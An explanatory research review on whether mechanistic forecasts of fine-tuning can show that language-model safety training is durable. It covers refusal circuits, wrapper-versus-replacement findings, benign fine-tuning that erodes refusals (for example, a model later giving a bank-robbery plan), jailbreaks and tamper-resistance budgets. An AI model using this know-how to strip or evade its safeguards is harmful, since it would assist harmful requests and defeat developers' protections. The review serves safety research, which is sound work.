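# Can mechanistic forecasts of fine-tuning support claims that safety training is durable?

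## What is being forecast, and what does "durable" mean?

A mechanistic forecast of fine-tuning is a prediction, fixed before a training run starts, about how the run will change the inside of a language model. Such forecasts matter for AI safety because developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training often weakens those refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Tests can reveal the damage after training, but a good forecast would reveal it early enough for the developer to change the plan.

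Developers build chat models in stages. During pretraining, a neural network acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers follow this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that score well. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. Later fine-tuning means any training after safety training, by anyone and for any purpose.

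*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, responds when a user asks how to rob a bank. The original model refuses. After a short run of extra training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, it responds with a plan. If the extra training is instead an equally short run on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, it still refuses. Both datasets are benign. The researchers repeated this across eight chat models and five datasets and measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. It rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of their 138 fine-tuned models.

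A forecast would, roughly, have had to identify Alpaca as the dangerous dataset using only the original model and the two datasets. For the forecast to be mechanistic, the prediction would also have to be based on what happens inside the model.

### Circuits, reuse and replacement

Here, a mechanism is the set of internal components and representations that cause a behaviour, so interfering with them changes the behaviour. A circuit is a sparse set of components that can produce the behaviour on its own. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal circuits in three pretrained models that had no safety training. The intact models refused between 16% and 48% of a set of harmful requests. Each model refused every request when the researchers switched off all but a small group of neurons (under 1% of the candidates), and refused none when they switched off only that group.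 A weak form of refusal can therefore exist before a model is trained to refuse.

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on a single checkpoint (one saved version of a model), the circuits they found overlapped by only 26% on average. Anyone forecasting what will happen to the refusal mechanism therefore has to specify which components they mean.

Reuse means that fine-tuning changes how strongly or when the model uses an existing mechanism, and leaves the mechanism largely as it was. Replacement means that fine-tuning builds a different mechanism, which takes over the behaviour. An idealized picture in *TuCo* (2025), a paper on how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, makes the contrast easier to see. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running internal state x. Suppose that the pretrained model consists of a set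 of circuits C₁ and that fine-tuning creates additional circuits C₂. Layer *l* then updates the state like this:

x(*l*+1) = x(*l*) + [sum of the outputs of C₁] + [sum of the outputs of C₂]

Suppose fine-tuning can also strengthen or weaken the C₁ terms. In reuse, those adjustments account for most of the change in behaviour, while in replacement, C₂ produces the behaviour. Circuits in real networks are not labelled, and many cases presumably lie in between.

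Sycophancy is a fairly clean case of post-training reusing existing machinery. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"), and a common explanation is that post-training teaches them to. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced the habit in multiple-choice tests to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and found that these heads already existed in the pretrained models. Copying the heads' pretrained query and output weights into a finished chat model barely changed its behaviour, which is hard to explain if post-training had built the habit into those weights. Yet about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, were enough to make a pretrained model follow hints in chat format. Post-training seems to have changed when and how strongly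 the models used machinery they already had.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers the other end of the range, tasks that are new to a model. The neurons that look important for such a task before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern it afterwards. This is a limiting case of replacement, because a model that cannot do a task has little to replace. The tasks were also ordinary skills such as arithmetic, not refusal.

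A fine-tuned model can reuse its refusal mechanism and still stop refusing. If fine-tuning leaves the mechanism intact but makes the model use it half as strongly, that still counts as reuse, but the model may well explain how to rob a bank when asked.

### Two forecasts that are easy to confuse

"Predicting what fine-tuning will do to safety" can refer to two different predictions, and they happen at different times.

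One forecast is made before safety training. Given a pretrained model and a plan for its safety training, the forecaster predicts which mechanism will produce refusals in the finished model. This could mean predicting whether training will strengthen the weak circuits that Yu and colleagues found or build a new mechanism.

The other forecast is made before later fine-tuning. Given a safety-trained model and a new dataset, the forecaster predicts whether training on that dataset will disturb the refusal mechanism, either by replacing it or by weakening it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one signal that could help with this prediction. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it would push the model's weights, and the method looks for examples that push the weights in the same direction as unsafe behaviour does. It can process a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples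 in about an hour on eight high-end processors. Such a signal can flag risky data without identifying any mechanism, so it is at most one part of a mechanistic forecast.

A mechanistic claim of durability needs both answers. Knowing the mechanism is not enough, as the bank example shows. The model was identical before the Alpaca and GSM8K runs, so whatever produced its refusals was identical too, and only the data determined the outcome.

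Knowing the data is not enough either. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made several versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining text, then gave them all the same SFT. The versions scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. After identical DPO, the version whose pretraining ended on generic web text lost 32.2 points of refusal, while the version whose pretraining ended on safety-related text lost 24.0. Lu and colleagues did not locate the internal difference responsible, but there must have been one, and it had not shown up in the usual behavioural tests.

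Once safety training is over, a developer can examine the finished model to find out what in it produces refusals, instead of having to predict this. The effects of a future fine-tuning run still have to be predicted, because there is no fine-tuned model to examine yet.

### Durability as a bounded claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if modifying the model's weights cannot remove it, or if removal becomes significantly harder. That is a sensible everyday definition, but "significantly harder" leaves a lot open. A version that somebody could check needs four quantities: a set A of changes to the model, a budget B, a floor g on general ability, and a limit h on harmful compliance. Safety training is durable with respect to these if:

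for every change in A that costs at most B and keeps general ability at or above g, harmful compliance stays at or below h.

Most of the parts have precedents. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets a maximum acceptable harmfulness and measures an attacker's budget in training steps. It calls resistance "strong" if harmfulness never crosses the threshold, however long the attacker trains, and "weak" if crossing it takes more steps than the budget allows. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget. It excludes attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because they could train a model without safeguards instead.

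The floor on ability excludes changes that wreck the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a broad knowledge and reasoning test. Without this condition, some models scored as very harmful even though they were too damaged to offer much practical help. The benchmark's budget also includes 40 attempts to find good settings for each attack on each model. A budget that counts training steps but ignores this search would miss much of what a determined attacker does.

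The choice of A can determine whether the claim is true, even when the original model stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before any further training. Suppose h is 5% and A contains only short runs on GSM8K and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In Cao and colleagues' six runs of this kind, harmful compliance stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%, which fits the claim. If A also includes equally short runs on Alpaca and two other instruction-style datasets, the claim is false, because harmful compliance in those nine runs was between 34% and 59%.

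A list of datasets does not fully specify A, because results also depend on the random seed. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times with different seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by as much as 26 points. In 4 of the 40 pairings of model and dataset, some seeds were above their ten-point threshold and others below it. The members of A are therefore individual runs, and a claim about every member of A must hold for every seed as well as every dataset.

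Qi and colleagues recommend that developers of AI safeguards limit their claims the way certifiers of household safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks.

### Three sets of later changes

A company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data is in the same situation as in the bank example, with A containing benign customer jobs. Because the company runs the training itself, it can inspect the data, cap the budget, test the result and decline to serve a model that fails. It must also keep hostile jobs out of A, which is not trivial because customers can craft harmful training data to evade a provider's filters, as Hossain and colleagues note.

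OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. But Thinking Machines lets customers fine-tune its first model, Inkling, on the company's own platform, and anyone can also download the weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). When a model's weights are public, a claim about customer jobs covers only part of the fine-tuning it will undergo.

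The developer's own further training is a smaller and better-specified set of runs, perhaps a single planned one, but it still needs checking. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family, stage by stage. On a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, and the instruction-following version gave them to 3.0% after SFT. DPO then raised the rate, which was 3.9% after the final RL stage. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% after the final stage. With h at 5%, the later stages would pass on SORRY-Bench and fail on AILuminate, so a claim about h must also name the set of requests used to measure the rate.

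Hostile modification of released weights is the hardest case, and durability against it is called tamper resistance. Qi and colleagues distinguish an average-case safety problem, in which ordinary users remove safeguards by accident, from a worst-case security problem, in which the developer wants to stop any adversary from removing them. After release, the developer cannot inspect the data, enforce a budget or withdraw a bad result. A forecast would have to hold for fine-tuning runs that nobody has described yet, by people who may have read it and can look for what it omits.

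### Forecast and diagnosis

Most research on the insides of language models is diagnosis, in which someone trains a model and then examines it to explain what happened. Chen and colleagues therefore call interpretability "retrospective". Cao and colleagues' main experiment is also a diagnosis. They fitted a linear classifier, called a frozen probe, on the original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests at the last word of the request as well as it had before fine-tuning. The separation shrank at the last position before the answer begins, and it shrank most where refusal had weakened most.

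That helps explain why the Alpaca model assists with the robbery, but it also shows how much hindsight can help in choosing where to look. A forecaster who had chosen to watch the last word of the request would have correctly predicted no change there and learned nothing about refusal. A prediction fixed in advance therefore has to specify where to look.

Setting criteria before an analysis does not turn a diagnosis into a forecast. Gupta and colleagues set pass or fail criteria for some of their tests in advance and reported which were not met, which is good protection against wishful reading. But the published checkpoints at the centre of those tests already existed, so the tests could not show that anyone would have predicted how training changed them.

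Chen and colleagues come closer to a real forecast. They do a trial run on 1% of the training data, extrapolate from the direction in which the weights move, and estimate which neurons will matter after the full run. The trial run doesn't disqualify this as a forecast, because they still make the prediction before the full run.

The hope is that forecasts of this type could work for refusal, as either a warning or reassurance. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed that fine-tuning often adds only a wrapper, a small, localized change on top of a capability that survives. A developer who learned in advance that refusal would be a thin wrapper could change the safety training or keep the weights private. A developer who learned that refusal would be deeply integrated with the rest of the model might want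 to cite this as evidence of durability in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough within a stated scope. Both uses assume that refusal lasts longer when it is more deeply integrated.

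## Where does the idea of a removable safety wrapper come from?

The idea comes from experiments on small networks. In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained networks to count letters and write children's stories, fine-tuned them to do something else, and then looked for the original ability. The experiments didn't test refusal, but the researchers had safety training in mind. If fine-tuning only hides what a model learned in pretraining, a model that refuses harmful requests still has the ability to help with them, and further training might uncover it.

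Fine-tuning could in principle delete an unwanted ability, change its output slightly, or leave it alone and strengthen a different one. All three can produce the same behavior. To tell them apart, Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks, where they could know exactly what a model had learned in pretraining and check what fine-tuning did to it.

### What counts as a wrapper

Their definition splits each input x into two parts, x = (xᵢ, x_d), where xᵢ identifies the task and x_d is the data. In "count the a's in *cabac*", the instruction to count a's is xᵢ and the string is x_d. A capability C corresponds to a function f that gives the right answer for each x_d. A model M has the capability if, for every input that calls for C, there is some layer *l* where

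Read_*l*(M(x)) = f(x_d).

Here Read_*l* is a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of layer *l*'s activity can recover the answer. The layer doesn't have to be the last one, so a model can have a capability that never shows up in its output.

Suppose fine-tuning then produces g ∘ f, which computes f and applies g to the result. C is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g ∘ f is correct on every example of the task, and *weakly relevant* if g ∘ f is correct on the fine-tuning examples but fails on others. With weakly relevant capabilities, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to a few components in the second half of the network, and they called g a wrapper in those cases.

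Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model that can count a's to count b's instead, but every string in the fine-tuning data happens to contain exactly one more b than a. The model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one, so f(x_d) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1. It then correctly answers eight for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but also answers eight for one with seven a's and three b's. The model seems to have learned to count b's, but removing the "+ 1" restores the original a-counter.

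In the safety version, f produces help with a harmful request and g turns that help into a refusal. The analogy is imperfect because the counting wrapper needs the number of a's as its input, while a model can refuse to explain how to rob a bank without first working out how to do it.

### What decided the outcome

For their main experiments, Jain and colleagues used a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with about three million parameters. They pretrained it on five kinds of counting and indexing tasks, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count b's. They varied how common b-counting had been in pretraining, from 0.1% to 30% of the counting examples, and how many fine-tuning strings contained the "one more b" shortcut, from none to all. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, using either one hundredth or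 one tenth of the average pretraining rate.

The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of some of these models at counting b's in strings where the shortcut doesn't work.

| Share of b-counting in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | Shortcut in 80% of data, lower rate | Shortcut in 80% of data, higher rate | Shortcut in all data, lower rate | Shortcut in all data, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
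| 0.1% | 27.1 | 8.9 | 85.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 30.5 | 3.6 |

A model that could already count b's kept doing so when 20% of the data contradicted the shortcut. A model that had rarely seen b-counting learned it from the same data at the higher learning rate, but mostly relied on the shortcut at the lower one. When the shortcut always worked, even the models that started at 99.9% largely stopped counting b's correctly elsewhere.

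This part of the work is the most useful to a forecaster, because the relevance of the existing capability, the learning rate and the reliability of the shortcut are all fixed before fine-tuning starts, and together they largely determined what the model learned. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar result from 2021, in which Lovering and colleagues found that two things predict how much a feature will influence a fine-tuned model: how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

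Jain and colleagues knew how relevant each capability was because they had written the pretraining data, but a forecaster with an ordinary language model would have to estimate that relevance.

### Looking for the old ability

Jain and colleagues used a pruning test to check whether the a-counter survived, since this can't be determined from accuracy on b's. They ranked neurons by how much deleting them should reduce the error on the original task, then deleted the top-ranked ones. In models with a weakly relevant capability and the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. Some improvement is unsurprising because they chose the neurons for this purpose, so the stronger evidence for a wrapper is how few neurons they needed to delete.

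They also fitted linear probes to the output of each of the network's six blocks to test whether the number of a's could still be decoded. It usually could, about as accurately as before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped only when the capability was weakly relevant and they used the higher learning rate. They fitted new probes for each fine-tuned model, whereas Cao and colleagues applied a frozen probe to chat models. A new probe can find information that the model no longer uses, so this test alone cannot establish that the old mechanism still works.

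The third test, reverse fine-tuning, is the most relevant to durability. Researchers train the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measure how many steps the old behaviour takes to return. If the ability survived fine-tuning, it should return faster than a model could learn it for the first time. Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and fine-tuned it to count a's.

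Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The control needed 4,500 steps, and it got there only with the higher learning rate. So the fastest recoveries were in models that had been able to count b's all along, where fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing skill. The textbook wrapper, "count the a's and add one", belongs to the weakly relevant case, where the saving was about a third. (It would presumably have been larger if the control had also had to use the lower rate.)

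Most of these models had lost the old skill as a side effect of learning a new one, whereas safety training deliberately discourages a behaviour. Jain and colleagues tested a case closer to safety training by training models to give a wrong answer when asked to count a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

A quick recovery does not necessarily mean that the mechanism was intact all along. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied how GPT-2 small, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". A known circuit of attention heads copies the right name, Rebecca, to the end of the sentence. The researchers fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended in random names instead. This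 damaged the circuit itself, and the heads that normally copy the name could no longer do so. A few passes through correct data then restored the original mechanism.

Recovery can therefore be fast whether the mechanism was damaged or only wrapped. Telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the model before retraining it, as Jain and colleagues did with pruning and probes.

### Stories without twists

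Counting letters is very different from writing English, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 91-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could follow instructions to include features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then fine-tuned them again on stories that all had twists to reverse the change.

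The experiment tested three ways of removing the twists. *Filtering* removes every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data. *Randomization* does the same, but also attaches the instruction to include a twist to stories without one, so the model learns to ignore the instruction. *Mix and match* filters the data and then replaces the label "foreshadowing" with "twist". The control model saw no stories with twists in pretraining. For models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, the table shows the percentage of generated stories that a classifier judged to have a twist.

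| How the twists were removed | Before reversal | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and mix and match | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All the fine-tuned models were well ahead of the control after 30 steps, but two of them had started ahead because fine-tuning had not removed twists very thoroughly. The fairest comparison is between randomization and the control, which both started at 12%. Randomization is also the most similar to safety training, because the model learns not to do what the user asks. The randomization model reached 56% in 30 steps and the control reached 31%, though the control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

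These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories. Such small samples could explain why mix and match went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%. The classifier was also wrong about 8% of the time. The models' prediction error on stories with twists depends less on small samples, and it supports the same conclusion. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also showed that fine-tuning had removed very little of the information about whether a story contained a twist, particularly at the lower learning rate.

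### When fine-tuning did replace the mechanism

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely" alters a model's underlying capabilities. Their paper is about fine-tuning with learning rates well below those of pretraining, and some of its results changed when the rate increased. People sometimes remember the conclusion as "fine-tuning only ever adds a wrapper", but the experiments don't support a claim that strong.

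The clearest example used Tracr, a tool that converts a program into transformer weights. Jain and colleagues used it to build a model that counts a's, so they knew the original mechanism exactly. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using strings without the shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.01, the model started attending to b's but still attended to a's, and reverse fine-tuning easily recovered the a-counter. At a rate of 0.1, the model learned to count b's perfectly, but training distorted the original mechanism and the model solved the task in a different way. Reverse fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001 then couldn't recover the a-counter.

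That looks like replacement, and it means two models can both count b's almost perfectly while only one has kept its old ability. But the threshold does not apply to every network. In networks that had learned to count through ordinary training, reverse fine-tuning still worked after fine-tuning at a learning rate as high as the pretraining average. Compiled models have unusually sparse weights, which may make them easier to damage.

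So a forecaster can't assume that safety training is a removable wrapper, and must at least know the planned learning rate. When the concern is tamper resistance, the attacker chooses that rate, and a developer's forecast for one rate may not apply to others.

### From counting to refusal

A year later, two members of the original team and their colleagues imitated safety training more closely in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024). Their prompts combined an operation with text to perform it on. Whether a prompt was safe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". They trained small transformers to carry out the safe instructions and to answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" symbol, which served as the refusal.

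They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning, which trains the model towards the preferred answer and away from the unsafe one. For each, they examined how safety training changed the weights in the later layers. Let W be a layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW the change. For an internal state **a** that enters the layer, the new output is

(W + ΔW)**a** = W**a** + ΔW**a**.

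One can write any fine-tuning in this form, so the equation alone is no evidence of a wrapper. The evidence is that ΔW mostly affected unsafe prompts. For safe prompts, ΔW**a** was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost as before. For unsafe prompts, it was larger and pointed in directions that W hardly used. As a result, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters inside the model. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised training did on the same data.

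To test whether ΔW caused the refusals, Jain, Lubana and colleagues then replaced it with αΔW and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed how the model responded to unsafe prompts. With α above 1, the supervised model became harder to trick and still performed well on safe prompts.

This is the best support in either paper for the idea that safety training makes a small, specialized change and leaves the model otherwise much the same. It also suggests a weakness, because when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) succeeded, the model's internal states resembled those for safe prompts, so ΔW barely affected them and the model carried out the unsafe instruction.

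However, jailbreaks change the prompt, not the weights. They can show that ΔW fails to act on some harmful requests, but not how much later fine-tuning it would take to remove ΔW. A thin change may not be easy to remove.

The researchers found similar clusters when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. This is encouraging, but the chat versions had general instruction training as well as safety training, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training alone produced the clusters. The synthetic refusal is also about as simple as a refusal can be. Always outputting the same symbol may require a smaller change to the model than explaining a refusal, suggesting alternatives or answering part of a request.

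### How far the small models generalize

The wrapper idea spread quickly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, cited the 2023 experiments among the evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes "shallow edits", and inferred that training a model to be harmless "may be cheaply undone". A related idea, the surface alignment hypothesis, holds that supervised fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities from pretraining. The evidence for it comes from larger models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recounts that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant, and that the training mostly affects words that carry style.

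Evidence from inside larger models is mixed. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models, and found that they mostly reused the same internal channels but changed how strongly they used them. Similarly, Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on correct sentences and found that, after 100 passes through the data, the model still used the same method. Fine-tuning had strengthened the name-copying circuit and added components that did the same job.

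However, GPT-2 small could already do that task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studied tasks where fine-tuning substantially improves performance and found that new circuits emerged, mainly through new connections between components. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simple network, fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pretraining while preserving the useful ones already there, which counts against a universal rule that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper.

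These findings are reasonably consistent if reuse is common when a model already has most of what a task needs, and less common when it doesn't. Refusal could be either case, because pretrained models sometimes refuse, as the circuits found by Yu and colleagues illustrate, but not reliably. Experiments on the counting and story models can't show how much of a finished chat model's refusal was already present before fine-tuning.

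A forecaster would also need to measure relevance in a model whose training data are too large to inspect. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how difficult this can be even in a toy setting. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned them on a new geometry task. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

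The models whose weights changed least tended to generalize best. Models with poor internal maps of the cities usually still learned the fine-tuning examples, but by reshaping those maps. Whether a model reused or reshaped its maps therefore depended on how good they were, which pretraining performance barely reflected.

Yang and Park tried to predict which models would generalize well. The tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss contained only 2 of the 15 that did, about what chance would give. They also ranked the models with a linear probe before any fine-tuning, and the top tenth contained 7 of the 15. The probe detected something real about the models' internals, but it missed more than half of the models that generalized well.

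## What carries refusal in real chat models, and what changes when it weakens?

In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues found the weak refusal circuits in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. These models are much larger than those in the counting and story experiments.

They searched among the neurons of the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Their method gives every neuron a switch, called a mask, and learns which switches to leave on while the model's own weights stay fixed. Any setting of the switches divides the neurons into a candidate circuit C and a remainder R. The method runs the model once with only C active and once with only R active, and adjusts the switches to minimize

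[C's error at producing refusals] + [R's error at producing harmful answers] + λ × [size of C].

A circuit therefore scores well if it is small and can refuse without the other neurons, and if those other neurons help with the request once it is gone. (Attention heads stay on throughout, so "without the other neurons" means only the MLP neurons.)

The resulting circuits contained between 7,677 and 10,376 neurons, under 1% of the candidates. Each circuit refused every harmful request tested, all from a dataset that the search had not used.

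Switching off thousands of neurons might damage refusal no matter which neurons they are, so Yu and colleagues also switched off the same number of random neurons. The table covers 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It shows the percentage that each model refused and the percentage of its answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Refused: intact | Refused: circuit off | Refused: random off | Unsafe: intact | Unsafe: circuit off | Unsafe: random off |
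|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 0 | 38 | 48 | 91 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 89 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 88 | 35 |

The Llama result is the cleanest, because removing random neurons barely changed how often the model gave unsafe answers. In Qwen, random removal raised unsafe answers by 31 points and circuit removal by 56, so more than half of the effect occurred without targeting the circuit. The Mistral control looks good, but according to the paper's appendix, this model is the instruction-tuned version, which had already gone through some post-training. Each model's control also used only one random draw of neurons.

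The search also never penalizes a circuit for refusing harmless requests, so a group of neurons that makes the model refuse everything would satisfy it. The experiment is good evidence that pretrained models contain circuits that can produce refusals, but weaker evidence that these circuits respond specifically to harmful requests.

### One checkpoint, many circuits

Yu and colleagues found circuits in a single checkpoint that could each produce refusals alone, even though they overlapped by only 26% on average. Overlap here means the neurons in both circuits as a percentage of those in either, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. Random groups of this size would share about 1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but no single circuit is the sole refusal mechanism.

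The researchers then put the pretrained Llama model through supervised safety training and searched again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. Consecutive circuits overlapped by 98% at the beginning and by 78% after 20 checkpoints. The pretrained model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with those from several checkpoints later.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as gradual drift in the mechanism. They may be right, but the search itself could account for some of the change. If a checkpoint contains many circuits that work equally well, the search can move from one to another even when the model hasn't changed. Repeating the search on one checkpoint, starting each time from the previous circuit, would show how much the circuit changes for this reason.

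This makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning has reused the refusal mechanism or replaced it. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the mechanism will stay in place, then checks by searching for the circuit before and after fine-tuning. An overlap of 26% would look like replacement, but two searches of an unchanged model can also overlap by only 26%. The forecaster would have to compare the result with that baseline, or test whether the old circuit still produces refusals in the fine-tuned model.

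Safety training can also put refusal in more than one place. Before training, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 50% of the HarmBench requests. When Yu and colleagues restricted supervised safety training to the existing circuit's neurons, the rate fell to 5%, averaged over four seeds. When they restricted it to a random group of neurons of the same size, the rate still fell to 20%.

### From recognizing harm to refusing

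Yu and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, so they could not compare them with attention heads. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and its post-trained version.

Each layer of a transformer updates the running internal state twice, first with the output of its attention heads and then with the output of its MLP. For each update, Weng and colleagues fitted a linear probe to test whether it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They also measured how far it pushed the model towards refusing, using a score for any internal state h:

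R(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c).

Here z_r and z_c are the scores the model's output layer would give to words typical of refusal and of compliance if it read h directly. An update's contribution to refusal is the change in R that it causes. Subtracting the average contribution for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones shows how much of the contribution is specific to harmful requests.

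The probes could already detect harmful requests in the pretrained models, more easily from attention than from MLPs, and post-training did not systematically make this easier. It had a larger effect on the MLPs' harm-specific contribution to refusal, which rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in 12. Weng and colleagues also checked whether the MLPs were simply pushing harder towards all kinds of words. The MLPs pushed towards refusal words about 1.1 times as strongly as towards matched control words before post-training, and 4.2 times as strongly afterwards.

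The contribution also shifted towards the output. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the pretrained models and 64% in the post-trained ones. This shift is less certain than the increase, because the two kinds of model received differently formatted inputs. In six pairs measured on the same input and at the same position, the increase remained, but its distribution across layers varied from model to model.

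A further experiment tested whether the two steps are connected. The researchers altered the output of attention in earlier layers, which changed the final refusal score. Restoring the original outputs of the later MLPs removed much of that change, so at least some of attention's influence on refusal passes through those MLPs.

Post-training therefore seems to reuse an existing ability to recognize harm and strengthen a later step that turns recognition into refusal. The measurements don't show whether that step grew out of weak circuits like those Yu and colleagues found.

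In six models that reason before answering, the later step happened mostly just before the first word of the answer, when the MLPs contributed strongly to refusal after contributing little during the reasoning.

### What benign fine-tuning disturbs

If refusal depends on both steps, it can fail at either. The model's internal states might stop differing between harmful and harmless requests, or they might still differ while the model refuses less often. Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities, which can't be told apart by the refusal rate alone.

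Their 138 fine-tuned models started from chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained only a small set of added weights in 120 of the runs and all the weights in the other 18, which used two of the chat models.

Chat software adds a few standard tokens (units of text) after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. These tokens are part of the chat template. Cao and colleagues examined the model's internal state at the last token of the request, when the model has just processed the full request, and at the last token of the template, just before it produces the first word of its answer.

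For each position and layer, they fitted a frozen probe using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested it on 288 other requests of each kind.

One of their measures is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The other measure concerns distance:

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

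The *retention* is the fine-tuned model's d′ divided by the original model's. A retention of 1 means the two groups are as far apart as before fine-tuning.

At the request's last token, the AUROC was at least 0.9987 and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened (harmful compliance had risen by at least ten points) and 0.87 in the others. Across all the models, retention at this token tended to be lower where harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

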